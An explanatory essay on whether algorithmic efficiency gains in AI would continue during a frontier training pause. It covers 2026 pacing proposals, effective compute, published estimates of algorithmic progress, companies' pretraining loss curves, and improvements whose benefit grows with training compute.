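# Whether algorithmic AI progress continues during a frontier training pause

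## What a frontier training pause stops and what it leaves running

A frontier training pause halts or caps the training of AI models larger or more capable than any that exist. It would stop the biggest training runs, but most other research could continue, depending on the pause's terms, including research into getting more capability from the same amount of computing. Some people who study AI policy expect small experiments to keep improving efficiency, so that capability would jump once the pause ended. Others reply that the benefits of the most valuable improvements appear only in very large runs, or can be confirmed only there, so a pause would slow this research too.

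The disagreement took on practical importance in 2026. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the number of signatories on 28 July, and the count later reached 1,171. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower capability gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined legislation in November and called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed, in the company's *People must remain in control of the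 future*, that laboratories agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. They would loosen the limits as safeguards improve, and they suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) noted that they did not say where the first limit should be set or who would check compliance. Anyone who drafts such a limit also has to decide how to treat progress that doesn't need a larger training run.

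### From an idea to a finished model

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, they run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it gives high probability to whatever comes next. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. Researchers track pretraining by measuring the model's loss on text outside its training data. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word), so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

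Post-training turns the resulting base model into a useful system. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. Models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code at this stage, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss does not measure these gains.

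Both stages use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, which researchers count in FLOP. A common approximation for pretraining is C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A new method normally goes through many much smaller trials before it is used in a run of that size. Suppose a researcher thinks a different optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters, would help. The researcher trains two small models, one with each rule, and compares their losses. If the new rule gives a lower loss, the researcher repeats the comparison at several larger sizes and fits a scaling law, a curve that relates loss to compute, to forecast the result at full size. The developer puts the method into a final run only after these tests,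 because a mistake there can waste months. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, mentions outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs. The compute used in all the earlier trials is called experiment compute.

### What a cap on one run forbids

In the simplest kind of pause, a law or agreement caps the compute any developer may use for a single training run. Other versions would restrict total research compute or the capability of the finished model.

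Such a cap still allows the first steps of the sequence: the researcher may think of the new optimiser, run the small comparison, repeat it at larger sizes and fit the curve. The researcher may not carry the comparison past the cap, because the limit applies to test runs as well as commercial models. The developer may train a model exactly at the cap, but not the larger one for which the forecast was made. Collecting and filtering data, writing faster code and serving users all continue. Post-training of existing models continues too, unless the terms count its compute towards the limit.

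The cap also does not limit the number of runs. Under a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run, a developer whose chips can perform 10²⁷ operations in a year could train ten models at the cap, or a thousand at one hundredth of the cap. All the chips it had reserved for a bigger model would become available for experiments.

A recent delay at Anthropic was narrower than a cap and shows that a stop can apply to a single stage of training. Amodei's November essay disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's parameters and its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and a commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and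 would now spend the time and compute on post-training them. A delay to pretraining alone would leave the company free to do so.

### Effective compute when training compute stands still

Algorithmic progress, or software progress, is any change of method or data that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability. The usual way to express it is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match the old method's performance. If L_old(C) and L_new(C) are the losses that the two methods reach with training compute C, the gain G at that C is the number that satisfies

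L_new(C) = L_old(G × C).

If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the loss that the new method reaches with 10²⁵ FLOP, G is 3. The same definition works with benchmark scores instead of loss.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares the gains from better model recipes with those from better training data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took one published recipe, which embodied that year's known changes in architecture, optimiser and settings, and one public body of training text. They trained models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better recipes cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 3.7 over the period, and better data cut it by a factor of 12.0. If the two factors multiply, the 2025 recipe and data together needed about one forty-fourth of the compute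 needed in 2019. Patel and Han warn that benchmark scores are noisier than loss, and their runs were at least a million times smaller than those behind frontier models.

Effective compute puts methods and machines on one scale:

E = A × C

Effective compute is C × A, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods relative to a baseline of 1. Suppose a cap holds C at 10²⁶ FLOP and researchers then make the methods four times as efficient. A run at the cap now has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It performs like a run at four times the cap with the old methods, even though the developer has complied with the rules.

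A perplexity limit like the one OpenAI has in mind would catch this run, because a lower loss counts against the limit whether it came from more chips or better methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute because efficiency gains appear to make up a very large part of the recent acceleration. Gains from reinforcement learning would still escape such a limit, since pretraining loss does not depend on them.

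Whether efficiency gains show up during a pause or after it depends on what the developer may train. Under a plain compute cap, a developer can retrain at the permitted size every few months and use each gain as it arrives. Under a complete halt on new frontier models, the gains accumulate. The efficiency gains that researchers have found during a pause but not yet used in a frontier run are the algorithmic overhang. If A has gone from 1 to 4 during a halt, the first run afterwards starts with four times the effective compute of the last run before it, even on the same chips. Any chips the developer bought during the halt multiply this further. Many writers use "overhang" to mean only that extra hardware.

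Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, plots the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. gw suggests an ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, after which it scaled up on hardware it already had. gw treats this as the default hypothesis and does not claim to have established it. Even if it is right, the fall in loss is a weak guide to how much overhang a real pause would build up, because it combines growth in A with growth in C, and because no rule kept OpenAI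 from running large tests during those two years.

### Why efficiency might keep rising, and why it might slow

Participants in online AI safety forums have argued at length over whether algorithmic progress would continue during a pause. The case that it would rests on two premises. The first is that researchers discover improvements mainly through many runs far smaller than a frontier model's. The second is that a method that does better in small runs also does better in large ones, by an amount that researchers can forecast with a fitted curve. If both hold, a cap on the largest run removes little that researchers need, and algorithmic progress continues.

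It is possible to say how much a pause would then achieve. Let g_A and g_C be the yearly growth rates of log A and log C. Raising effective compute by a factor F takes log F / (g_A + g_C) years without a pause and log F / g_A years with C frozen. The pause stretches the wait by a factor of

1 + g_C / g_A.

If methods and compute have contributed equally to past growth, the factor is 2. On this reasoning, even a permanent cap would only double the time to any given level of effective compute. The measured rates in the next section raise or lower this factor, but it stays finite as long as A keeps growing at a steady rate.

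*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) reports a similar forecast. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, put Anthropic's six-week delay into its quantitative model of AI development. With other research continuing, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The result also depends on the group's assumptions about how research responds to compute, so it illustrates the case for continued progress more than it tests it.

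The opposing case disputes the assumption that A keeps growing steadily. Its main premise is that the largest gains depend on scale, so G rises with C. For example, a method might have a gain of 1.1 at 10²⁴ FLOP and 5 at 10²⁸. Under a cap of 10²⁶, researchers would see a difference barely distinguishable from noise and might drop the idea. The second premise is that developers can confirm that a method works in a large model only by trying it at full size. A method that helps a small model may correct a weakness that a large model does not have, or it may clash with another component of the full system. If either premise holds for a large share of progress, g_A falls when C stops growing. The wait then grows by a factor of (g_A + g_C) / g_A′, where g_A′ is the lower rate under the pause. With equal past contributions, halving g_A raises the factor from 2 to 4, and cutting it to one tenth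 raises the factor to 20.

Reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning is often cited as a method that works only with sufficiently capable models. The base model must sometimes reach a right answer, because otherwise there is no success to reward, so researchers who had only very weak models would have seen almost no benefit. But today's frontier models would remain available for experiments during a pause, so researchers would miss only the methods that need a model stronger than any that exists now.

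Critics of the claim also object to the use of past trends. Efficiency rose in years when compute was rising too, and developers used much of that compute for the experiments behind the new methods. We therefore cannot infer from the historical rate of A how A would change if compute were held constant. Defenders reply that a cap on single runs does not hold experiment compute constant, since developers can keep buying chips and running as many permitted trials as they like. This answers the objection about the number of experiments, but not about methods whose benefits appear only above the cap.

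In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress with a fixed amount of compute. Davidson judges that additional research labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without compute becoming a bottleneck, and concludes that this rules out the strongest claims that compute limits everything. Much algorithmic progress might still depend on methods that emerge only at new scales, in which case progress might be much slower if training compute could not grow. Davidson counts METR's statement that it sees no foreseeable bottlenecks as evidence against this possibility, but still thinks compute bottlenecks are plausible later on.

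## How fast the compute needed for a given capability has fallen

How much a compute cap would slow AI depends on how quickly methods and data keep improving. Most central estimates suggest that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of two to ten each year, with wide margins of error. At a factor of three a year, a developer could use 10²⁵ FLOP today to match a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train two years ago.

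Researchers estimate this rate in two main ways. One is to fit an equation to many released models, with separate terms for compute and date. The other is to pick one level of capability and track the least compute anyone has used to reach it. Both methods require each model's release date, capability and training compute, but the leading companies rarely publish training compute.

### Fitting an equation to many models

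Newer language models tend to be larger than older ones as well as better designed, so a plot of performance against time mixes two effects. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, separated them by adding time to a scaling law. They started from

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

where L, N and D are again the loss, the parameters and the training tokens, L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. They then replaced N and D with effective values that grow exponentially with the year of publication. A model from 2023 counts as if it had more parameters and more data than a model of the same size from 2018. The growth rate that best fits the data is the rate of algorithmic progress.

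Ho and colleagues used data on about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with their losses on three established collections of text. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a fall of about 2.8× a year (1.8× to 5.3×). Growth in compute improved performance more over the period than better methods did. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of their equation. Their preferred version gives the same gain at every scale, but versions in which the exponents α and β change over time predicted the data almost as well, so we cannot tell from this evidence whether gains depend on scale.

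Loss on old text collections is a poor guide to recent models, and a single benchmark soon becomes too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that

score = σ(s × (M − H))

where M is the model's capability, H is the benchmark's difficulty, s sets how steeply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. The benchmarks overlapped enough from model to model for 1,324 scores to fix every M and H.

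Capability then had to be split between compute and methods. The paper uses

M = k ln C + q

where C is training compute, k is the capability that extra compute buys, and q is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but shared a recipe. Three families from Meta qualified (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, q rose by 0.297 a year. A developer with unchanged methods would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute to get the same improvement.

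This 6× estimate has a range of 1× to 50×, largely because k is in the exponent. The LLaMA 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20×. Ho and colleagues could not explain the LLaMA 3.1 result and trust it less, noting that it is far above the central estimates in the 2024 paper and in a 2025 paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. When they followed the models with the highest q at each date, instead of the most capable ones, they found 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×. All these figures assume that k is the same for every recipe, which again makes the gain equal at every scale. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test that assumption.

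### Holding the capability fixed

Tracking the least compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance takes fewer assumptions. In an early example from image recognition, Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented published models and found that the most efficient needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, to match its performance. They trained the models themselves, so they knew how much compute each one used.

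With released language models, the method often leaves only a handful of points for each level. A researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the published estimates in a 2026 essay for its newsletter and found some lines with slopes of 30,000× a year or more. The researcher treats these as outliers and gives more weight to the median line. The essay also makes a simpler comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that took about as much compute to train but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Based on the relation between compute and MMLU scores among other GPT models, this difference implies that the compute needed for a given score fell by 2× to 5× a year.

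Controlled experiments avoid guesswork about compute, but so far they have been run only at small scale. Patel and Han measured the combined gains from recipes and data between 2019 and 2025, which were equivalent to about 1.9× a year. This figure would understate progress at the frontier if gains grow with scale.

The essay estimates that the compute needed for a given capability is currently falling by about 10× a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×. This is a personal judgement, described in the essay as one that could change from one day to the next, and not Epoch AI's official view. The published estimates it reviews have intervals ranging from 1.1× to 300×.

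| Estimate | What it covers | Rate per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models with the best methods | 9× | 3–40× |
| Patel and Han | Trial runs at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.9× | – |
| Epoch AI essay | Best guess, all training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

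The essay argues that several approaches are unlikely to all point to rapid progress by coincidence. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI researchers led both Ho papers and much of the work relies on similar data. A figure as high as 10× a year would also make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, which is odd because the two models' designs are fairly similar. The author suspects that better data and improvements whose benefit grows with compute explain much of the difference.

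### What could bias the estimates

Errors in estimates of training compute directly distort the estimated rate of progress. If researchers compare two models released two years apart and underestimate the newer one's compute by half, that model looks twice as efficient as it is. This inflates the yearly improvement factor by about 41 per cent.

Any equation in which efficiency depends only on the date treats all laboratories as equally skilled at a given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimates in either direction, and according to the Epoch AI essay, growth might be as much as nine times slower than its own author estimated in a paper. Measured progress would be too slow, for example, if the laboratories with the best methods also trained the biggest models, because the equation would attribute some of the methods' effect to compute. It would be too fast if unusually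 skilled laboratories made up more of the data in later years.

Developers can also train models specifically to do well on the tests. Scores then rise faster than ability on real work, which makes efficiency appear to improve more than it has. According to the essay, this probably exaggerates progress only a little, because some of the gains carry over to other tasks.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, can produce enormous apparent reductions in compute. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the capability of BERT, an early language model, and took 3 per cent of the compute. If a dataset lists only DistilBERT's own training run, efficiency seems to have improved more than thirtyfold, even though making DistilBERT required training BERT first. Ho and colleagues dropped known distilled models for this reason. The problem is serious for forecasts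 about a pause. Tracking the least compute needed for a fixed capability mainly measures progress in matching existing models, which does not show that developers could build a better model with the same compute as before.

Post-training can distort the result in either direction. The 2024 estimate leaves out post-training improvements, so it misses much of the progress since reasoning models appeared. But if researchers count a reasoning model's higher scores and omit the compute spent on its reinforcement learning, they make the methods look more efficient than they are. Companies publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to correct this reliably.

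### What the loss curves add

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their models, which outsiders previously had to infer. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's code and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November.

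Most of the fall in required compute after GPT-4 came in 2026. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which is almost three years older, and infers that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold acceleration using 13 models, with the unreleased one left out of the fit. METR puts the speed-up at four to ten times, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), but measures of overall capability did not accelerate as much. In a research note on 5 December, METR hypothesised that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

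Part of the bend in OpenAI's curve may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. It is unclear whether the published values correct for this. The sample of code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Critics add that newer models may do well because their training data contain more code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that measuring perplexity on code, web pages or other text made little difference to the main result across 19 models with publicly available parameters. This makes a large distortion less likely, although Ivanov did not test OpenAI's private sample.

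Anthropic's curve is less dramatic. 机器之心 reports losses of 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023, 0.279 for the Sonnet models from mid-2024 to early 2025, and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, an average fall of about 0.020 a year. Released models had improved only to 0.248 by August. Unreleased models then improved from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November. That is more than twice the earlier pace, but three models over three months are weak evidence of a new trend. Ending the curve with unreleased models also exaggerates the bend, because older models are plotted only at their release dates. The internal model from August already came close to the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic has released. The two companies used different texts, so their losses are not comparable.

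Neither curve separates better methods from more compute, because both plot loss against time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Calculating a rate of algorithmic progress also requires knowing how much extra compute lowers loss when methods stay the same. Suppose ten times the compute lowers OpenAI's loss by 0.10. The recent fall of 0.156 a year would then be equivalent to a 36-fold annual rise in effective compute. If OpenAI also used ten times as much actual compute each year, better methods would account for a factor of only 3.6. If ten times the compute lowers loss by just 0.05, the same fall implies a 1,300-fold rise in effective compute and leaves a factor of 130 for methods. Unless both the growth in compute and its effect on loss are known, the curve is compatible with almost any rate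 in the table above.

Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress and believes that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, as long as it did not restrict its internal research. This is good evidence that recent gains did not depend on ever larger runs. However, Anthropic gave only an upper bound for most of the models, and no series of figures from which to calculate a yearly rate. Kaplan also considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

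The gains from post-training, which loss does not capture, can be large. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores below o3, at 137. To estimate this effect for models with public parameters, Ivanov held perplexity fixed and found that their scores on the index still rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the pace of the best such models. Ivanov doubts whether the share would be the same for the leading closed models.

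### What a two-year pause would accumulate

If a pause froze training compute for two years and efficiency kept improving at its past rate, by a factor of r a year, efficiency would be r² times as high at the end. The last column below shows how many times longer a given rise in effective compute would take under the freeze than if training compute also grew fourfold a year, a rate chosen for illustration.

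| Yearly rate | Gain after two years | Effective compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run | Wait multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4× | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 |
| 3× | 9× | 9 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 |
| 10× | 100× | 10²⁸ | 1.6 |
| 50× | 2,500× | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 1.4 |

If algorithmic efficiency improved 2× a year, two years of research would replace one year of the assumed growth in compute. At 10× a year, two years would replace more than three years of that growth, and by the end of the pause a developer could match an existing frontier model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using 10²⁴ FLOP. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that leaks or theft could give other developers unused methods before a pause ends.

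The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues allows a similar calculation without an assumed growth rate for compute. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and they estimate that better methods alone would have raised it by about 0.3. Freezing compute would therefore make a given improvement take about 1.8 times as long. Their range for methods alone is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the improvement could take anywhere from 1.1 to 5.5 times as long.

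All these calculations assume that methods would have improved just as fast if the largest runs had stopped growing. The Epoch AI essay gives some support for this, since capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. But laboratories faced no cap on the size of their experiments that year. If much of the measured progress came from methods that pay off only in larger runs, the estimated fourfold, ninefold and hundredfold gains would all be too high.

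## Improvements whose benefit grows with training compute

Some training methods save little compute in a small run and a great deal in a large one. Researchers call an improvement scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain changes, usually upwards, as training compute grows, and scale-independent if the gain stays about the same. Some of the past progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new methods may have come from a few older ones whose gains grew with each larger run, and a pause would stop that part of the progress.

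### How the gain grows

The part of the loss that training can remove, called the reducible loss, usually follows a power law, which means that it falls by a fixed percentage each time compute doubles. Suppose the old method's reducible loss is aC^(−α) and the new method's is bC^(−β), where a, b, α and β are constants. If the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with some other amount C′:

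bC′^(−β) = aC^(−α)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

and the gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

f(C) = C / C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1−α/β)

If α and β are equal, the exponent on C is zero and the gain is constant. If β is larger, the new method's curve is steeper and the gain keeps growing as long as both power laws hold. With α = 0.06 and β = 0.10, the exponent is 0.4, so each hundredfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by 100^0.4, or about 6.3. A method that halves the compute needed at 10²⁰ FLOP would cut it by a factor of about 13 at 10²² and 80 at 10²⁴.

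In this formula, C is the compute that the old method would have needed. A legal cap applies to C′, the compute a developer actually uses with the new method. Measured against C′, the gain grows with the power β/α − 1, which is 0.67 in the example, so a hundredfold larger run multiplies the gain by about 22. This differs from the figure measured against C, although both describe the same pair of curves, because a hundredfold increase in C′ corresponds to a more than 2,000-fold increase in C.

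The curves may also cross. Below the crossing point, the gain is less than 1, so the new method performs worse than the old one even though it performs better at larger scale.

### Tracing past progress to particular inventions

The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues compounds to a 22,000-fold fall in required compute between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible. The group, based mainly at MIT, published the first version in November 2025 and a revision with several changed results in November 2026.

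The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers replace one component of a model with an older equivalent and measure how much more compute the model then needs. The test model was a Transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. The gains below are from the revised text and refer to the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

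| Component | Older choice | Newer choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which rescales values inside the network | After each block | Before each block | 1.87× |
| Optimiser | SGD | AdamW | 1.67× |
| Position encoding, which marks the order of tokens | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44× |
| Activation function, applied inside each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Schedule for the size of training steps | Earlier schedules | Cosine decay | Under 1.05× |

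These gains do not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted normalisation, position encoding, activation function and schedule together, efficiency fell by 1.33×, not the 3.55× implied by the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may do worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts no longer fit it. Testing parts one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed, and multiplying separately measured gains would overestimate the algorithmic overhang.

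A larger change came in 2017, when the Transformer began to replace the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. To reach a loss of 5.3, a modern Transformer needed 7.9× less compute than an LSTM according to the paper's revised version, and 6.28× less according to the first version. The total in the first version was only about 60× at small scale, far below 22,000×, even after adding outside estimates for better data, better tokenizers and a newer Transformer design.

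To see whether larger runs could account for the difference, the group trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million on the same web text. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best runs above 10¹⁶ FLOP. In the revised version of the paper, the exponent is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. With these exponents, the formula above implies that the gain grows by a factor of about 3.6 for each hundredfold rise in the LSTM's compute, or about 6 for each hundredfold rise in the Transformer's. In the first version, the gain grew even within the tested range, from 6.28× at a loss of 5.3 to 26× at a loss of 4.4. The modern Transformer and the one with four older components had almost the same slope, as did Transformers trained with different optimisers, so the benefit of those smaller improvements appears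 not to depend on scale, at least at these sizes.

The other large scale-dependent gain came from correcting how developers split extra compute between parameters and training text. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan advised putting most of it into parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and text should grow in proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so a developer with a hundred times the compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. If the developer instead made the model 25 times as large, the compute would cover only four times as much text, and the shortage of data would hurt performance more with each further increase in compute.

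Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the earlier advice wasted, assuming that the Chinchilla equation is correct and that developers had followed that advice. The two rules give similar results within the range that Kaplan's team tested and diverge above it. In the first version of the calculation, the correction improves compute efficiency by 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and by nearly 10× at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Later researchers traced the original error partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 experiments. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, suggests that the error lasted two years because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it took an expensive series of large runs.

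The revised text gives total progress as 3,360×. Scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of this on a logarithmic scale, which is needed because gains from different sources multiply. These changes contributed a factor of about 1,270, and everything else contributed about 2.7. The 2.7 is roughly the 1.33× from the four smaller components multiplied by 2× for mixture-of-experts designs. The group took the 2× figure from other studies.

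The first version gives a different total, 6,930× for 2012 to 2023, as does the abstract by Gundlach and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The abstract attributes close to 90 per cent of the logarithmic gain to scale-dependent changes. The first version also gives 21,400×, but that figure extends to 2025 and to runs of 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The revised total for the inventions that the group examined falls short of the 22,000× they set out to explain by a factor of about 6.5.

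### Why the yearly rate depends on the baseline

Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then invent nothing for seven years, but keep enlarging their training runs. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold in that time, anyone who measures progress against the LSTM will find an improvement of about 39 per cent a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses an example like this to argue that much of the rate of progress found by Ho and colleagues is an artefact of their method.

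In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues made the same comparison with their fitted curves. They took a series of modern Transformers whose compute grew by about 4.2× a year, as it did at the frontier. Efficiency rose by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but did not rise relative to ordinary Transformers, because the series included no new methods after the start. A steady rate of efficiency gain may therefore reflect steady growth in compute, which a cap would stop. The group concludes that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

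A developer entering a pause already uses Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, and neither can provide further advantage while the size of the largest run stays the same. New gains would have to come from new methods or data, and past growth in the advantage over an LSTM is a poor guide to how many such methods or data sources are left.

### Whether the extrapolation can bear the weight

The LSTM runs used less than about 10¹⁷ FLOP each. The paper extended the fitted curve by about five orders of magnitude to reach the compute of a leading 2023 model, by its own measure, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP lies almost four orders beyond that. The Epoch AI essay on software progress criticises this extrapolation because the scale-dependence might itself change with scale. Hans Gundlach told the essay's author that the experiments were so small because compute was limited.

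Small errors in the exponents have large effects at that distance. According to the revised text, changing them by 25 per cent moves the total from 3,360× to as little as 485× or as much as 35,860×. Even 485× would be a large gain, but the range is too wide to determine how much of the 22,000× comes from scale-dependent methods.

The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to enlarge Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on enlarging LSTMs. They put equal effort into tuning the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for both designs, but other settings also matter. When they switched off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, the loss of one LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. Results in the optimiser tests also depended on settings. SGD did very badly when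 the model processed more than 128 text sequences per step, and much better at 64 with settings from a recent study. A better recipe for large LSTMs might steepen their curve and shrink the Transformer's advantage. LSTMs might also stop improving altogether at some size, in which case the true advantage would be larger than the formula predicts, since no amount of extra compute would let them catch up.

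Other research gives partial support. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech models, but Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between designs in machine translation, including some that combined the two. The first version of the MIT paper extrapolated a 91× advantage for Transformers at 2017 levels of compute. Ho and colleagues had attributed about 60× to the switch to Transformers, and Sanderson and colleagues (2025) estimated 20× to 50× at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. These figures are of similar size, which makes it more likely that the Transformer's advantage grew well beyond the 6× to 8× measured in tiny models. They provide little evidence of how far it grew after 2017.

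### Mixture-of-experts models

An ordinary, or dense, Transformer uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing network that sends each token to only a few of them, so developers can add parameters without adding much compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons and credited the design with at most a 2× gain at every scale, because they considered the evidence too uncertain to support more. In their revised text, they acknowledge that newer ways of increasing the number of experts may give gains that depend on scale, but say these fall outside the period they studied.

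The best direct evidence for such growth comes from *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for which the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, the researchers held the compute per token fixed and varied the number of experts from 2 to 256. At every budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, loss fell as the active share of the experts shrank. For a given design, the saving over a dense model also grew with the budget.

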